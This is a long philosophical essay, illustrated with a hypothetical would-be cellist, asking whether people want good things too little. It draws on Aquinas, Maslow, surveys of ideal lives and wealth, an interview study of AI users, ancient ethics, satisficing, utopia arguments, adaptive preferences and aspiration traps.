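If a low opinion of herself stops Ana, she should become more willing to try if a good teacher tells her she has a fine ear and she believes it. The explanation doesn't apply to her if she already expects to play well, or if her low opinion of her talent is accurate. Aquinas makes the explanation harder to rule out by adding that pusillanimity can come from pride, when a person clings to his own opinion that he is incompetent. If Ana is proud in this way, a teacher's praise would have no effect on her, so the test has to depend on what she comes to believe about her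 playing, not on what people tell her.

The American psychologist Abraham Maslow thought that people also fear their abilities when they see them clearly. He wrote in *Notes on the B-Values* that "we fear our highest possibilities", and that in their best moments people thrill at what they might become but also shiver with awe and fear. He named this fear the Jonah complex, after the prophet who ran from the task God gave him. According to Academy of Ideas' *Why we Fear our Highest Potential* (2025), Maslow thought it was widespread. The psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman, in *Fearing Growth*, quotes an unpublished 1966 essay in which Maslow partly blames other people for this fear. Someone who expects society to punish her for being superior learns to act humble, and eventually throws away some of what she could have been.

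Maslow offers little evidence for this. He says here what "we" feel, without counting how many people feel it or comparing those who flee their talents with those who don't. His claim that a person is evading the task "for which she was born" also assumes that there is such a task. Jonah is an odd example, too, because in the Bible he explains that he fled because he knew God would be merciful to the city he had to warn, and he didn't want it spared. Moses and Jeremiah would have suited Maslow better, since they told God they weren't up to the job. Aquinas excuses them because they didn't refuse obstinately.

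The part about punishment is at least testable. If Ana fears what people would think of her for excelling, she should be happy to practise where nobody can hear, and she should grow more reluctant to play for others as she improves. If she is no keener to play alone than in front of her friends, or if she stops worrying once she plays well, she does not have a Jonah complex and may just be afraid of playing badly.

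### Recoiling from what a good demands

Medieval writers also described people who know that a good is open to them and are saddened by it. They called this *acedia*. Aquinas defines it as sorrow about the divine good, in which a person who loves God would rejoice. English translations of Aquinas use "sloth", which suggests laziness, but he argues that avoiding effort can't be what makes acedia a distinct vice, because many vices make people avoid a spiritual good that is tiring or gets in the way of comfort. DeYoung's *The Vice of Sloth* (2007), in The Other Journal, finds a similar distinction in John Cassian, who wrote for monks. A monk who skipped his work was slothful only if he was also resisting the life he had committed himself to.

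In *Aquinas on the Vice of Sloth* (2011), DeYoung asks how acedia is possible if, as Aquinas believes, people always pursue what seems good to them. How could the greatest good make anyone sad? Part of the answer is that it doesn't seem good to the person at the time. Aquinas describes acedia as sorrow over something that appears evil but is really good, and says that in serious cases the flesh has prevailed over the spirit.

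He also says that nobody can stay long with something painful, so the person runs from it and looks for pleasure elsewhere, and those who find no joy in spiritual things turn to bodily ones. Some despair of the goal itself. Others lose heart about the harder steps towards it, so what looks like a low opinion of oneself may really be a recoil from the good. The person may be restless rather than idle, moving from place to place or from one curiosity to the next. An essay on acedia from Biola University suggests a comparison with "endless entertaining electronic diversions", and also with ever-longer working weeks. Ana's videos would be an example of the first.

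Strictly, acedia is about God, so Ana cannot have it about a cello, but her reluctance could have the same structure. To become a cellist she would have to give up her evenings, be bad at something for years, and perhaps stop being the person her friends know. She might shrink from all that even if the cello would be worth it. V(cello) already subtracts the burden of learning, so her reluctance must involve more than disliking that burden. Either it is greater than the burden warrants, or the prospect of succeeding troubles her too.

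Scholars disagree about whom acedia afflicts. DeYoung emphasises resistance to the demands of love, which suggests that it afflicts people who hold back. *Vicious Sorrow* (2017), a close reading of Aquinas, attributes acedia to people who have embraced those demands and are overcome by sorrow in the middle of their efforts. If that is right, acedia helps explain why a student six months into her lessons begins to dread them, but explains little about why Ana has never started. Cassian's bored monk fits this reading. Around noon, hungry and hot, he starts to believe that distant monasteries are much better than his own. He undervalues the good he has chosen and overvalues the alternatives. If acedia generally works this way, it makes people undervalue whatever they have committed themselves to, whether or not it is the better good.

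Aquinas makes one prediction that we could check. He says that dwelling on the object of lust makes the temptation worse, but that the sorrow of acedia fades as people think more about spiritual goods, because those goods become more pleasing to them. So if Ana is recoiling from the cello, spending ten minutes a day thinking about what it would be like to play should make her less reluctant, even if she learns nothing new and thinks no better of her talent. Aquinas's account would not fit her if she dreaded the cello more after a month of this. It also would not fit if she gladly took up the cello once her teacher halved the practice, since that would suggest that she had only disliked the work.

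## How much people want, and whether wanting little is a mistake

All these explanations apply only if people do settle for less. One way to check is to ask people to imagine there are no limits and say how much of a good thing they would like. If having more would take no money or effort and carry no risk, neither laziness nor prudence can explain a modest answer.

### Ideal lives

*How much is enough in a perfect world?* (Hornsey, Bain and colleagues, 2018) reports two surveys about people's ideal lives, the first of 2,392 adults in nine countries and regions and the second of another 5,650 in 27. People chose their ideal levels of health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100, where 100 for happiness meant only happiness and no sadness ever. Average answers mostly fell between 70 and 80. In the first survey, more than a third of people wanted complete health,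 but fewer than one in ten wanted complete happiness.

People could also write in any IQ and any lifespan they liked. In the first study, the average ideal IQ was about 123, well short of the 160 the researchers labelled "exceptionally gifted". The median ideal lifespan was 90 years if people aged normally, and 120 if a magic pill kept them young. Even with the pill, only 29 percent wanted to live for ever.

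Whether 75 out of 100 is too little happiness to want depends on what makes a life good. Someone who chooses 75 might reasonably think that a life at 100, in which they would feel no sadness when a friend died, was missing something. On an objective list theory they could be right, but a hedonist would have to call their choice a mistake.

People in countries shaped by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism asked for less, averaging 72 in the second study against 78 elsewhere. Hornsey and colleagues had predicted this, since these traditions teach that good and bad experiences come together and turn into each other. Rating habits probably don't explain the whole difference. People in some cultures avoid the ends of rating scales, which could produce the same gap, but the gap also appeared in the lifespans people wrote in for themselves, and it mostly disappeared when they described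 an ideal society. People in the Philippines and Indonesia, which are Asian countries outside these traditions, also had some of the highest ideals. However, the researchers never measured the way of thinking they believe explains the difference.

In *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024) reanalysed data from 61 countries and similarly found that the ideal of being as satisfied with life as possible was most typical of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The researchers treat happiness as one part of a good life, alongside meaning, harmony and spirituality. If they are right, someone who asks for less happiness may do so because they want more of something else.

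The answers about lifespan are less reliable, presumably because most people have never needed to settle on a number. With the pill, the median in Peru was 150 years in the first study and 500 in the second, while in China it was about 200 in the first and 120 in the second.

How long people want to live also depends on the old age they picture. *To Live or Die* cites a survey of 715 students in Austria, Norway, Poland and Russia, 74 percent of whom did not want to reach 100. In *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016) asked 1,000 Americans to choose between living to 85, 120, 150 or indefinitely. When they promised a youthful mind or a youthful body, but not both, about 65 percent chose 85. When they promised both, 80 percent chose 120 or more, including 42 percent who chose to live indefinitely.

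Donner and colleagues were arguing for more research on ageing. When they repeated the survey with 1,500 other people, the contrast was weaker: 74 percent wanted to reach 120 if they were sure of their health, and 57 percent wanted to even without that guarantee. Still, many people who chose 85 were turning down a long period of frailty, not a long healthy life. They resemble Lewis's child with the mud pies, who can't picture the holiday, but a sentence about staying healthy was enough to change what they pictured. If a sentence can change someone's answer that much, her first answer is poor evidence that she wanted a long, healthy life too weakly.

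### Ten million dollars

Economics textbooks often say that people's wants are unlimited. Bain and Bongiorno (2022) tested this in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants* by asking 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal lives. Bain (2022) explains in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* that people might ask for less than they want because they imagine the long hours or the crimes it would take to get rich. So the researchers asked them to pick one of eight imaginary lotteries, with prizes rising tenfold each time from $10,000 to $100 billion, which would then have made the winner the richest person in the world. The odds were the same in every lottery, so choosing a smaller prize didn't improve the chance of winning.

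In every country, only a minority picked the top prize, ranging from 8 to 39 percent across samples. In 86 percent of the countries, most people picked $10 million or less. *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth* (Reynolds, 2022) reports that few people chose $1 billion, so answers peaked at $1 million to $10 million and again at the top prize.

Ten million dollars is far more than most people will ever have, and it would pay for Ana's cello, her lessons and every evening of the rest of her life. More money might do her little good, and $100 billion would bring bodyguards and letters asking for money. Someone who stops at $10 million may be right about what money is worth to her, though she may have overlooked how much good the rest could do for other people. Those who chose $100 billion mentioned social problems more often, but Reynolds notes that most of them would still have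 spent the money on themselves.

Some economists replied that better evidence pointed the other way. Richard Easterlin had used American surveys from 1975 to 1991, in which people said which of ten goods, including a second car and a holiday home, they had and which they wanted. He concluded that as people grew richer, their wants grew equally fast, leaving them about two goods short. Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people’s economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed the answers of all 11,865 respondents, where Easterlin had used subsets. They found that about a third had no unfulfilled wants, and that richer people had fewer. This seems like a better use of the data. But ten goods leave out most of what money can buy, which is a fair criticism of both studies. In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain says that reviewers made this criticism of the reanalysis, but that nobody had made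 it of Easterlin's work.

These results don't count against Lewis's claim that people undervalue the better goods, since hardly anyone thinks a second car is one of them. A person whose desire for money runs out at $10 million has more room to want friendship or music as much as they are worth, but a lottery with only cash prizes can't show whether she does.

### A magic wand

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic invited everyone with an account for Claude, its AI model, to be interviewed by a version of Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. They answered the question "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?", which let them choose between different kinds of goods.

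The largest group, 18.8 percent, wanted what the company labelled professional excellence, which meant handing over routine work to concentrate on more valuable work. Another 13.7 percent wanted personal transformation, 13.5 percent wanted help with managing life, 11.1 percent wanted free time, 8.4 percent wanted learning and 5.6 percent wanted creative expression. About one in ten mainly wanted something that would benefit society as a whole, such as cures for diseases.

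Many people began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what it would make possible for them, some turned out to want time with their families. A worker in Colombia said AI had let them cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. A freelancer in Japan wanted to spend less effort on clients and read more books. So a person's first answer may name only a means to what she wants, and someone who took it literally would give her a faster way to write emails when she wanted her evenings back.

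But the follow-up question may also have shaped the answers. "More time with my mother" sounds better than "more time on my phone", and few people would give an interviewer the second answer, even if it better predicted how they would use the time. Ana, whose evenings are already free, would probably have said that she wanted AI to free them for the cello.

These people had found Claude useful enough to keep using it and had volunteered to discuss it. Claude also sorted the answers, and it had to put each person in a single category, so someone who wanted shorter hours and a better career could have been counted under either. The percentages are therefore a rough guide to the kinds of things these users mentioned, and very weak evidence of how much people in general want. The question was about what AI would do "for you", so it is not surprising that most of the wishes were for improvements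 to ordinary life.

### In defence of wanting little

Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, would have thought many of these wishes still too ambitious. He divided desires into three groups. Some are natural and necessary, such as the desire for food when hungry. Others are natural but unnecessary, such as the desire for expensive food. He called the rest, such as the desire for fame, empty because they come from false opinions and have no limit. If he was right that freedom from pain is the greatest pleasure, then beyond a fairly low level, more goods don't make a person better off, and anyone who wants them is overrating them.

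Epicurus also argued, more practically, that simple wants are easy to satisfy, so a person who is happy with bread and water has little to fear from bad luck and will enjoy a feast all the more. This is a good argument even if he was wrong about the limits of pleasure. He considered friendship the greatest of the things that wisdom provides for a happy life, so he did not recommend wanting little of everything. He would have agreed with Lewis that people care too much about ambition, but he would have thought the desire for heaven was empty too.

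The Stoics set a different limit. They held that the only real good is virtue, which depends on us, while health, money and reputation depend partly on luck. A Stoic may prefer to have these things and take sensible steps to get them, but she should not let her happiness depend on them. The Stoic Epictetus compared life to a banquet where guests take a polite share of each dish as it comes round and don't grab at dishes that have passed. The Stoics thought people should want their own good very much but that most people were mistaken about what it was, so Lewis was wrong to blame them for the idea that wanting it is bad.

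Buddhists trace suffering to craving. The Pali word for it, *taṇhā*, literally means thirst, and the early texts describe it as a thirst for pleasures, for continued existence or for ceasing to exist. Satisfying a craving brings temporary relief, and the person learns to crave again. But Buddhists don't condemn every desire. In one early dialogue, a brahmin objects that nobody could use desire to end desire. The Buddha's disciple Ananda replies that the brahmin had wanted to come to the park, and that the wanting subsided when he arrived. Similarly, a wish to practise can fade once a person reaches the goal of the practice.

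All three traditions point to a cost that the undervaluation claim leaves out, which is the cost of wanting itself. Take Ana's one-in-three chance at a cello worth 10, against videos worth 2, and suppose that if she wanted the cello as much as it is worth, failing would hurt her by 4. Trying would then be worth

(1/3 × 10) − (2/3 × 4) ≈ 0.7,

and she would do better with the videos. Her desire for the cello would still be weaker than its worth warranted, so the undervaluation claim would be true of her. But strengthening her desire would make her worse off.

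The Stoics thought they could avoid this harm. Cicero reports their comparison with an archer who does everything he can to hit the target but doesn't regard hitting it as the good he is after. If Ana could practise in that spirit, failure would hurt her little, and the gamble would be worth close to its original 3.3. That may be possible with a cello, but it is less attractive with people. Epictetus advises a father kissing his child to remind himself that the child is mortal, so that he won't be distressed if it dies. A father who managed this would protect himself from grief, but perhaps only by caring less about his child than the child was worth.

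### Good enough

A person can also aim low because looking for something better takes time. In the 1950s the American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed that people *satisfice*, meaning they take the first option that meets some standard, which he called an aspiration level. (Economists use "aspiration" in a different sense from Callard.) Someone selling a house, for example, decides on a price and takes the first offer that reaches it instead of comparing every possible buyer. She raises the price if good offers come easily and lowers it if none come.

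Simon's satisficer doesn't undervalue the better option. She stops because she doesn't know where it is and looking for it is expensive. But her standard moves with the offers she receives, so if she has had only poor ones she will settle for little. (When people's wants themselves shrink to fit their options, philosophers speak of *adaptive preferences*.)

The philosopher Michael Slote went further. In *Beyond Optimizing* (1989) and an earlier paper, he argued that it can be rational to turn down something better even when it is free and within reach. In one example, you have had a good lunch and are working near a fridge full of snacks. You would enjoy one, but you don't bother because you are fine as you are. Slote also mentions a fairy-tale hero who can wish for anything and asks only that he and his family be comfortably off, which is very close to choosing the $10 million lottery.

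Critics such as Philip Pettit reply that if you judge the snack better, all things considered, you have a reason to take it and none to leave it. If you have a reason to leave it, such as not wanting to interrupt your work, the snack isn't better. Slote's examples seem reasonable partly because little is at stake. If someone could have ten more years with a friend, with no downside for anybody, and turned them down because she already had enough, we would wonder whether she understood what she was refusing. Ana's choice between 10 and 2 is closer to this case than to the snack case.

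In *On Settling* (2012), the political philosopher Robert Goodin defends settling because it makes striving possible. Nobody can pursue everything at once. A person who keeps reconsidering her job, her city and her marriage has little attention left for anything ambitious, and she can't make plans that depend on any of them. Ana might therefore settle for a decent teacher and an ordinary cello so that she can put her effort into playing well. Or she might decide not to be a cellist and put the time into something else. Goodin's argument gives less support to a person who settles for everything, because she isn't saving her effort for anything.

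Some psychologists have found that people who always try for the best are less happy. Barry Schwartz and colleagues (2002) gave people a questionnaire designed to distinguish these "maximisers" from "satisficers", who settle for what is good enough, with items such as whether they check other channels while watching television. Maximisers tended to report more regret and depression, and less happiness and satisfaction with life. Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006) followed students from 11 universities as they looked for jobs. The maximisers got starting salaries about 20 percent higher than the satisficers did, but felt worse about the search and its results.

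This doesn't show that aiming high makes people unhappy. Unhappy people may be more likely to regret their choices and keep looking. The questionnaire also mixed high standards with restless searching and difficulty in deciding, which later researchers separated. Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse (2008) built a scale that focused on wanting the best, and found that high scorers were not noticeably unhappier. If they are right, the harm comes from indecision and endless comparison, and someone could want a great deal without either. For example, Ana could want very much to play the Bach suites and still choose the first teacher she found.

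### The case for wanting much more

These defences assume that we already know roughly how good a life can be, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks we don't. His "Letter from Utopia" (2008) is written in the voice of an imaginary being in the far future, who says that our happiest moments are a faint sample of what its life is like. To get there, people would have to live far longer, think far better and become capable of much greater wellbeing. Elsewhere Bostrom imagines apes debating whether to evolve into humans and listing plenty of bananas among the advantages. An ape that thought bananas were the main benefit would miss nearly everything that makes human life good.

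The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar case without the fiction. He argues that our best experiences show how good life can be, because they have happened. They came from small changes in an ordinary brain, which runs on about 20 watts, and nothing in physics suggests that such a brain is near the limit of how good experience can be. People who imagine utopia as their present lives with the problems removed are therefore probably making the apes' mistake.

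This is a secular version of Lewis's sermon, with the advantage that it doesn't need an infinite reward. But it assumes two things that wonderful moments can't prove. The first is that a whole life could be like them, though an evening may be extraordinary partly because most evenings aren't. The second is that so great a change would be good *for us*. An ape might have done well to want more than bananas, but it isn't clear that it would have been better off becoming a human being, or that it would still have existed to benefit. If Ana's mind grew to the size of a planet, V would measure what the new life was worth to someone she might not recognise as herself.

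*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that a future could give everyone most of what they want for themselves and still miss most of the value that humanity might have achieved. Its example is a "common-sense utopia" that would delight most of us. A hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, war is over, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer.

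Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value by gambles, with extinction at zero. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the first and a 50% chance of extinction would be better than a guarantee of the second. A "mostly-great" future has at least half the value of the best one we could feasibly reach. If common-sense utopia is worth less than that, we should prefer a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction to a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Many people would recoil from this. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious, but they think our intuitions about such large stakes are unreliable.

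They argue, in part, that one flaw can ruin an otherwise excellent future. In a toy model, they treat the value of a future as five factors multiplied together, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future is worth about 0.03, while the best feasible one, at the 99.9th percentile, is worth about 0.48. Only about 1.5 percent of futures reach half that value.

This result depends almost entirely on multiplying the five factors. If we average them instead and change nothing else, about 69 percent of futures are mostly great. So we need to know whether the goods in question multiply or add. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a person who has everything except freedom from chronic pain or severe depression may be much worse off than someone who has it all, and multiplication suits that case. But a life without music doesn't spoil a person's friendships or health,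 so if Ana never learns to play the cello, she misses only what it would have added.

On views that count each additional good life equally, a perfect civilisation that filled our galaxy would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the attainable value, because our descendants could affect about 20 billion galaxies. Not everyone values numbers this way. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes an unpublished survey of 198 British people, of whom 69 percent preferred a world of 2 million people living for 100 years to one of 64 million living for 75, though the second world has 24 times as many years of life. They may be wrong, and a small survey can't settle the matter. But even if scale matters enormously, the people of common-sense utopia are no worse off because other galaxies are empty, so they may be failing to want what would be best overall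 without wanting too little for themselves.

The claim that the best experiences may be many times better than ordinary ones does concern a person's own good. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. They also quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, though they doubt he would have done so. Neither the survey nor the quotation shows how much such moments are worth, because an experience can be twice as intense without being twice as good, and people remember their most intense experiences partly because they were so unusual. Still, if the best experiences were even five times as good as merely pleasant ones, a person who wanted them only twice as much would want them far too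 little.

### Goods that nobody can picture

If these goods are beyond our imagination, it is hard to see how wanting them could tell anyone what to do. To choose between two actions, a person needs some idea of which one leads towards the good. An unimaginable good gives her no such idea, and anyone who wants her money or obedience can claim that giving it will lead her to that good.

Describing the good in more detail doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky reports that he collected descriptions of utopias, wrote some of his own and asked several hundred people to rate them. All of them averaged below 4 out of 5. He thinks utopias sound dull because they lack conflict, homogeneous because it is hard to describe many different lives at once, and alien because they leave out familiar things that people value. The highest-rated was a world in which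 people could do whatever they wanted as long as they didn't interfere with others, which is close to common-sense utopia. But Karnofsky notes that such a world isn't very compelling because it is hard to picture.

These ratings are weak evidence of what the utopias would be worth. As Karnofsky says, a description of the present day might have horrified most people a thousand years ago, although our world is probably much better than theirs. By the same reasoning, people may be delighted by a description of a world they would hate. When a good is far enough away, neither liking nor disliking the idea of it is strong evidence of its worth.

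Carlsmith thinks we should avoid destroying the chance of utopia and leave the details to people who are wiser and safer than we are, rather than try to plan it now. This gives some guidance to a society, which can prevent catastrophes and keep its options open without knowing what they will lead to. It gives an individual much less, since protecting humanity's long-term potential won't help Ana decide how to spend tonight.

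It matters whether a good is beyond everyone's imagination or only hers. Nobody has lived in Bostrom's utopia, but plenty of people have learned the cello, and she can ask them about it, including those who gave up. She also has some evidence of her own. If her best evening last year was at a concert, and she can barely remember any of the videos she watched, she has a reason to book one lesson, which she can do without picturing herself as a cellist.

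## Desires that shrink to fit the options

Someone who can't have a thing may stop wanting it without noticing why. Suppose Marta asked for cello lessons when she was ten, but her parents couldn't afford them. A year later she thought the cello was a gloomy instrument for posh children, although she hadn't heard anyone play one in the meantime. If she still thinks so at forty, she will turn down free lessons and sincerely say that she isn't missing anything.

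### The fox and the grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster called preferences like Marta's *adaptive*. In the fable behind his title, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster says this happens "behind his back", meaning that the fox's wants adjust to what he can get without his choosing it. In a preface to a later edition, the philosopher Richard Holton points out that the fable doesn't quite fit, because the fox is wrong about how the grapes taste, and eating one would correct him. If he had simply stopped wanting grapes, sweet or sour, tasting one wouldn't prove him wrong.

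Elster argues against the utilitarian idea that a just society satisfies people's wants as far as possible. In the chapter *Sour grapes*, he asks why we should judge a society by people's wants if the available options have already shaped them. The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he can't have them. Judged by his wants, he loses nothing by going without, but his opinion is a poor reason not to give him any. Holton adds that if people could adapt to anything, every policy would satisfy them equally well, so a government couldn't use their satisfaction to choose between policies.

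Learning can also lower a desire. Marta might have tried a friend's cello and hated it. We could offer her free lessons to find out whether it was that or the price that put her off. If she dislikes playing, she should still refuse, but if it was the price, her wish to play should return, though perhaps not at once.

People also lower their desires on purpose, as the Stoics recommended. Elster calls this *character planning* and doesn't object to it. Someone who plans her character usually learns to think more of what she has, while the fox thinks less of what he lacks, often more so than he needs to. But *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) argues that Elster never clearly distinguishes the two processes. The difference can't be that only one is conscious, because hunger and tiredness also arise unconsciously and nobody finds them suspect. It also isn't enough that a character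 planner acts on preferences about her own preferences. Colburn borrows Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife brought up to be obedient who wishes she didn't mind washing the dishes. Her wish to be obedient may itself have come from having no other life open to her.

Colburn's own answer is that sour grapes depends on staying hidden. He compares it to a cinema that flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. People who want ice cream at the interval will say it is because ice cream is delicious. If they find out about the frames they may still want some, but they will need a different reason. Similarly, Marta can't go on believing that the cello is gloomy while knowing that she believes it only because her parents were short of money. (The same test would catch an AI system that could change its users' tastes only if they didn't notice.)

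Sour grapes lowers the desire for anything out of reach, good or bad. A private jet is also beyond Marta's means, and she loses nothing by thinking jets are vulgar. Sour grapes could help to explain why people want the better goods too little, but only when those are the goods they can't get, which is most likely among the very poor. People can also want something more because it is out of reach, a tendency Elster calls counteradaptive.

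### Contentment in bad conditions

The economist Amartya Sen argued that satisfaction is a bad measure of welfare because people adapt to deprivation. His examples in *On Ethics and Economics* (1987) include a hopeless beggar and a dominated housewife who learn to take pleasure in small mercies. If we measure their welfare by their satisfaction, we miss much of their deprivation.

His most striking evidence came from a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In that survey, 48.5 percent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 percent of widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. Similar patterns appear in modern India. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* notes that wealthier Indians tend to report more illness than poorer ones, although the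 poor die younger. In *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, Onur and Velamuri (2018) compared people's reports with their diagnostic test results and found that the reports substantially understated both hypertension and lung disease.

These figures are better evidence of what people say about their health than of what they want. Hypertension often has no symptoms, so a man who has never seen a doctor may say he is healthy because nobody has told him otherwise. The widows might have compared themselves with other widows, or thought it improper to complain. Neither would mean they wanted health any less. Sen's argument doesn't depend on their wanting it less, because a government that relied on these reports would send its doctors to the wrong people whatever the cause.

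The philosopher Martha Nussbaum made adaptation central to her work on women's poverty. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), she argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. One of her cases is Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for years while men moved up to better-paid work, and accepted this as the way things were. Another is a group of severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They seemed to feel no anger about their situation before a government programme encouraged them to discuss it. Afterwards they began to protest and ask for clean water and electricity.

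The women may have wanted clean water even before, since they would surely have used a well if someone had dug them one. Burdman distinguishes between dimensions of desire. Measured by what they would have chosen, the women's desire may always have been strong, even if they rarely felt it or acted on it. They may have been resigned to dirty water without coming to think it was good enough.

Sen and Nussbaum propose measuring people's *capabilities* instead, meaning what they are able to do and be. In the village, we would check whether the women can get clean water, not whether they mind going without it. Measuring money isn't enough either, because someone in a wheelchair needs more of it to get around as easily as other people. Sen has avoided giving an official list of the capabilities that matter. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003), Nussbaum argues that the approach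 gives too little guidance without one, since some freedoms are trivial and others are harmful. She defends a list of ten capabilities that every just society should guarantee up to some threshold. Both would let the women decide whether to use their capabilities, so someone who can go to school may still choose not to.

This gives an estimate of V that doesn't depend on how much people want a good, though like any objective list, it needs defending. Clean water is easy to defend, but if a list includes things that some people say they can do without, the theorist has to explain why she knows better than they do.

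### Bargaining, testimony and reasons

The philosopher Serene Khader thinks theorists are too quick to assume that deprived people no longer see what is good for them. For example, a woman who eats last, after her husband and sons, and doesn't get enough may have worked out that she will depend on her sons in old age, and that a quarrel now could leave her without a home. An outsider may conclude instead that she no longer thinks she deserves food. She would rather eat properly and keep her home, but she doesn't have that option. Her choice shows how she ranks two bad options and very little about how much she values food.

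The right remedy depends on who is right. If the woman is bargaining, a pension or an income of her own would help her far more than a class on self-respect. Khader keeps the idea of adaptive preferences, but only for preferences that damage a person's basic flourishing, arose in bad conditions, and would probably change in better ones.

Elizabeth Barnes raises a different objection in *Disability and adaptive preference* (Barnes, 2009) and a later book, *The Minority Body*. Many disabled people say that they are glad to be as they are. Anyone who dismisses this as adaptation is already assuming that being disabled is worse than not being disabled, which is the point in dispute. The dismissal also does harm, because it gives everyone else a reason not to listen to the people who know most about being disabled. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) found that 54 percent of the people with serious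 disabilities they interviewed rated their quality of life as good or excellent. A sceptic can attribute these ratings to adaptation, but the people interviewed can reply that the sceptic has never lived with a serious disability.

But non-disabled people's preferences have adapted too. Someone who has always been able to hear has built her life around hearing, and her horror at the thought of deafness may be no better informed than a deaf person's contentment. Adaptation is therefore a reason to discount both reactions or neither.

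Jessica Begon suggests a way to keep Sen's argument while meeting part of this objection. She distinguishes preferences that are a bad guide to what is good for someone from preferences that are a bad guide to what society owes them. A woman who uses a wheelchair and has organised her life around the buildings she can enter may reasonably want nothing more. The town should still build ramps, and we can say so without judging her irrational or unhappy. This seems right about ramps, but it leaves open whether she wants too little, because it concerns what others should do for her rather than how good her life would be with more.

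The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends adaptation more directly. Many ordinary preferences adapted to what was available, including people's love for the towns they grew up in and the careers they fell into. On his view, such a preference can still give a person good reason to act if she would endorse it on reflection. If adapted preferences could never do this, hardly anyone would have reason to do anything. Friedman's obedient wife is a problem for this view, though, because she might endorse her obedience on reflection as firmly as someone else endorses her career. The standards she would use to judge her obedience may also have adapted to her situation.

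### Telling a wise adaptation from a harmful one

No single feature raised in this debate separates good adapted preferences from bad ones. People can adapt without noticing and still end up with a good preference, as when a man comes to love the only town he could afford. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* places the fault in people's reasoning, when they change what their stated reasons mean. Marta might do this if she once called music "serious" because it moved her and now calls it "serious" because it is no fun. That would be a confusion, but someone could also adapt badly without it, by no longer caring.

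How hard a person pursues a good is different from how much she thinks it is worth. A wise fox who can't reach the grapes stops jumping but still believes they are sweet, so he would eat them if the vine sagged. The fox in the fable has decided they are sour and would walk past them even then. While the grapes stay out of reach, both foxes are equally hungry, and the one in the fable may be happier. His mistake hurts him only if the grapes come within reach, or if somebody asks him whether it is worth lowering the vine.

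This suggests testing a preference by putting the good within reach, removing any penalty for taking it, and giving people long enough to find out what it is like. The woman who eats last passes if she eats properly once she has her own income. Marta fails if she refuses the lessons but is glad when a friend drags her to one. The test is less useful when trying the good changes the person judging it. A deaf person who gained hearing might come to prefer it after ten years, and someone who lost her hearing might come to prefer being deaf, but neither later preference would show that the earlier one was wrong.

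### How low aims keep themselves low

Economists have asked why people might keep aiming low even when something better is within reach. They use "aspiration" to mean a goal that a person measures herself against. Debraj Ray (2006) argued that people set these goals by looking at others who seem similar to them, and that the gap between a person's goal and her present position affects how hard she tries. She won't try if the gap is so small that she has no reason to, or so large that she has no hope of closing it.

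In *Poverty and Aspirations Failure* (2016), Patricio Dalton, Sayantan Ghosal and Anandi Mani modeled a version of this as a trap. A person's aspiration determines how much effort is worth making. Her effort determines what she achieves, which becomes her next aspiration. She mistakenly treats her current aspiration as fixed when she decides how hard to try, and doesn't foresee that success would raise it.

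A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could happen to Ana. Suppose she owns a cello and aims each year for a certain level of playing. Each level she reaches is worth one point to her. If she practises, she reaches level 6, but tiredness and lost evenings take away 7 points. If she only picks up the cello now and then, she reaches level 2 and loses no points. She also gets satisfaction worth as many points as the level she aimed for, but only if she reaches it. Next year she aims for whatever level she reached this year.

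| This year's aim | Score if she practises | Score if she doesn't | What she does | Next year's aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 + 2 − 7 = 1 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Doesn't practise | 2 |
| 4 | 6 + 4 − 7 = 3 | 2 | Practises | 6 |
| 6 | 6 + 6 − 7 = 5 | 2 | Practises | 6 |
| 10 | 6 − 7 = −1 | 2 | Doesn't practise | 2 |

Ana has two resting points. If she starts with an aim of 2, she stays there and scores 4 every year. If she starts with an aim of 4, she practises until her aim reaches 6, then stays there and scores 5 every year. At the low resting point, practising seems like a bad idea to her because she judges it by her present aim and expects a score of 1. She would lose 3 points in the first year but gain 1 point in each year after that, so she would come out ahead if she kept it up for more than four years.

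If Ana starts by aiming for 10, she gives up, feels bad about it, and aims for 2 the following year. Her score then doubles from 2 to 4, although she plays no better. Like the fox, she has made herself feel better by lowering her standard.

Dalton, Ghosal and Mani argue that rich and poor people make the same mistake but that it harms the poor more. Suppose practising took only 3 points off a richer woman's score, because she had a cleaner and shorter working hours. With an aim of 2, she would score 5 for practising and 4 for not, so she would practise despite her low aim. For a woman with two jobs, practising might take off 11 points. She then wouldn't practise whatever her aim, so she would need time or money rather than encouragement to aim higher.

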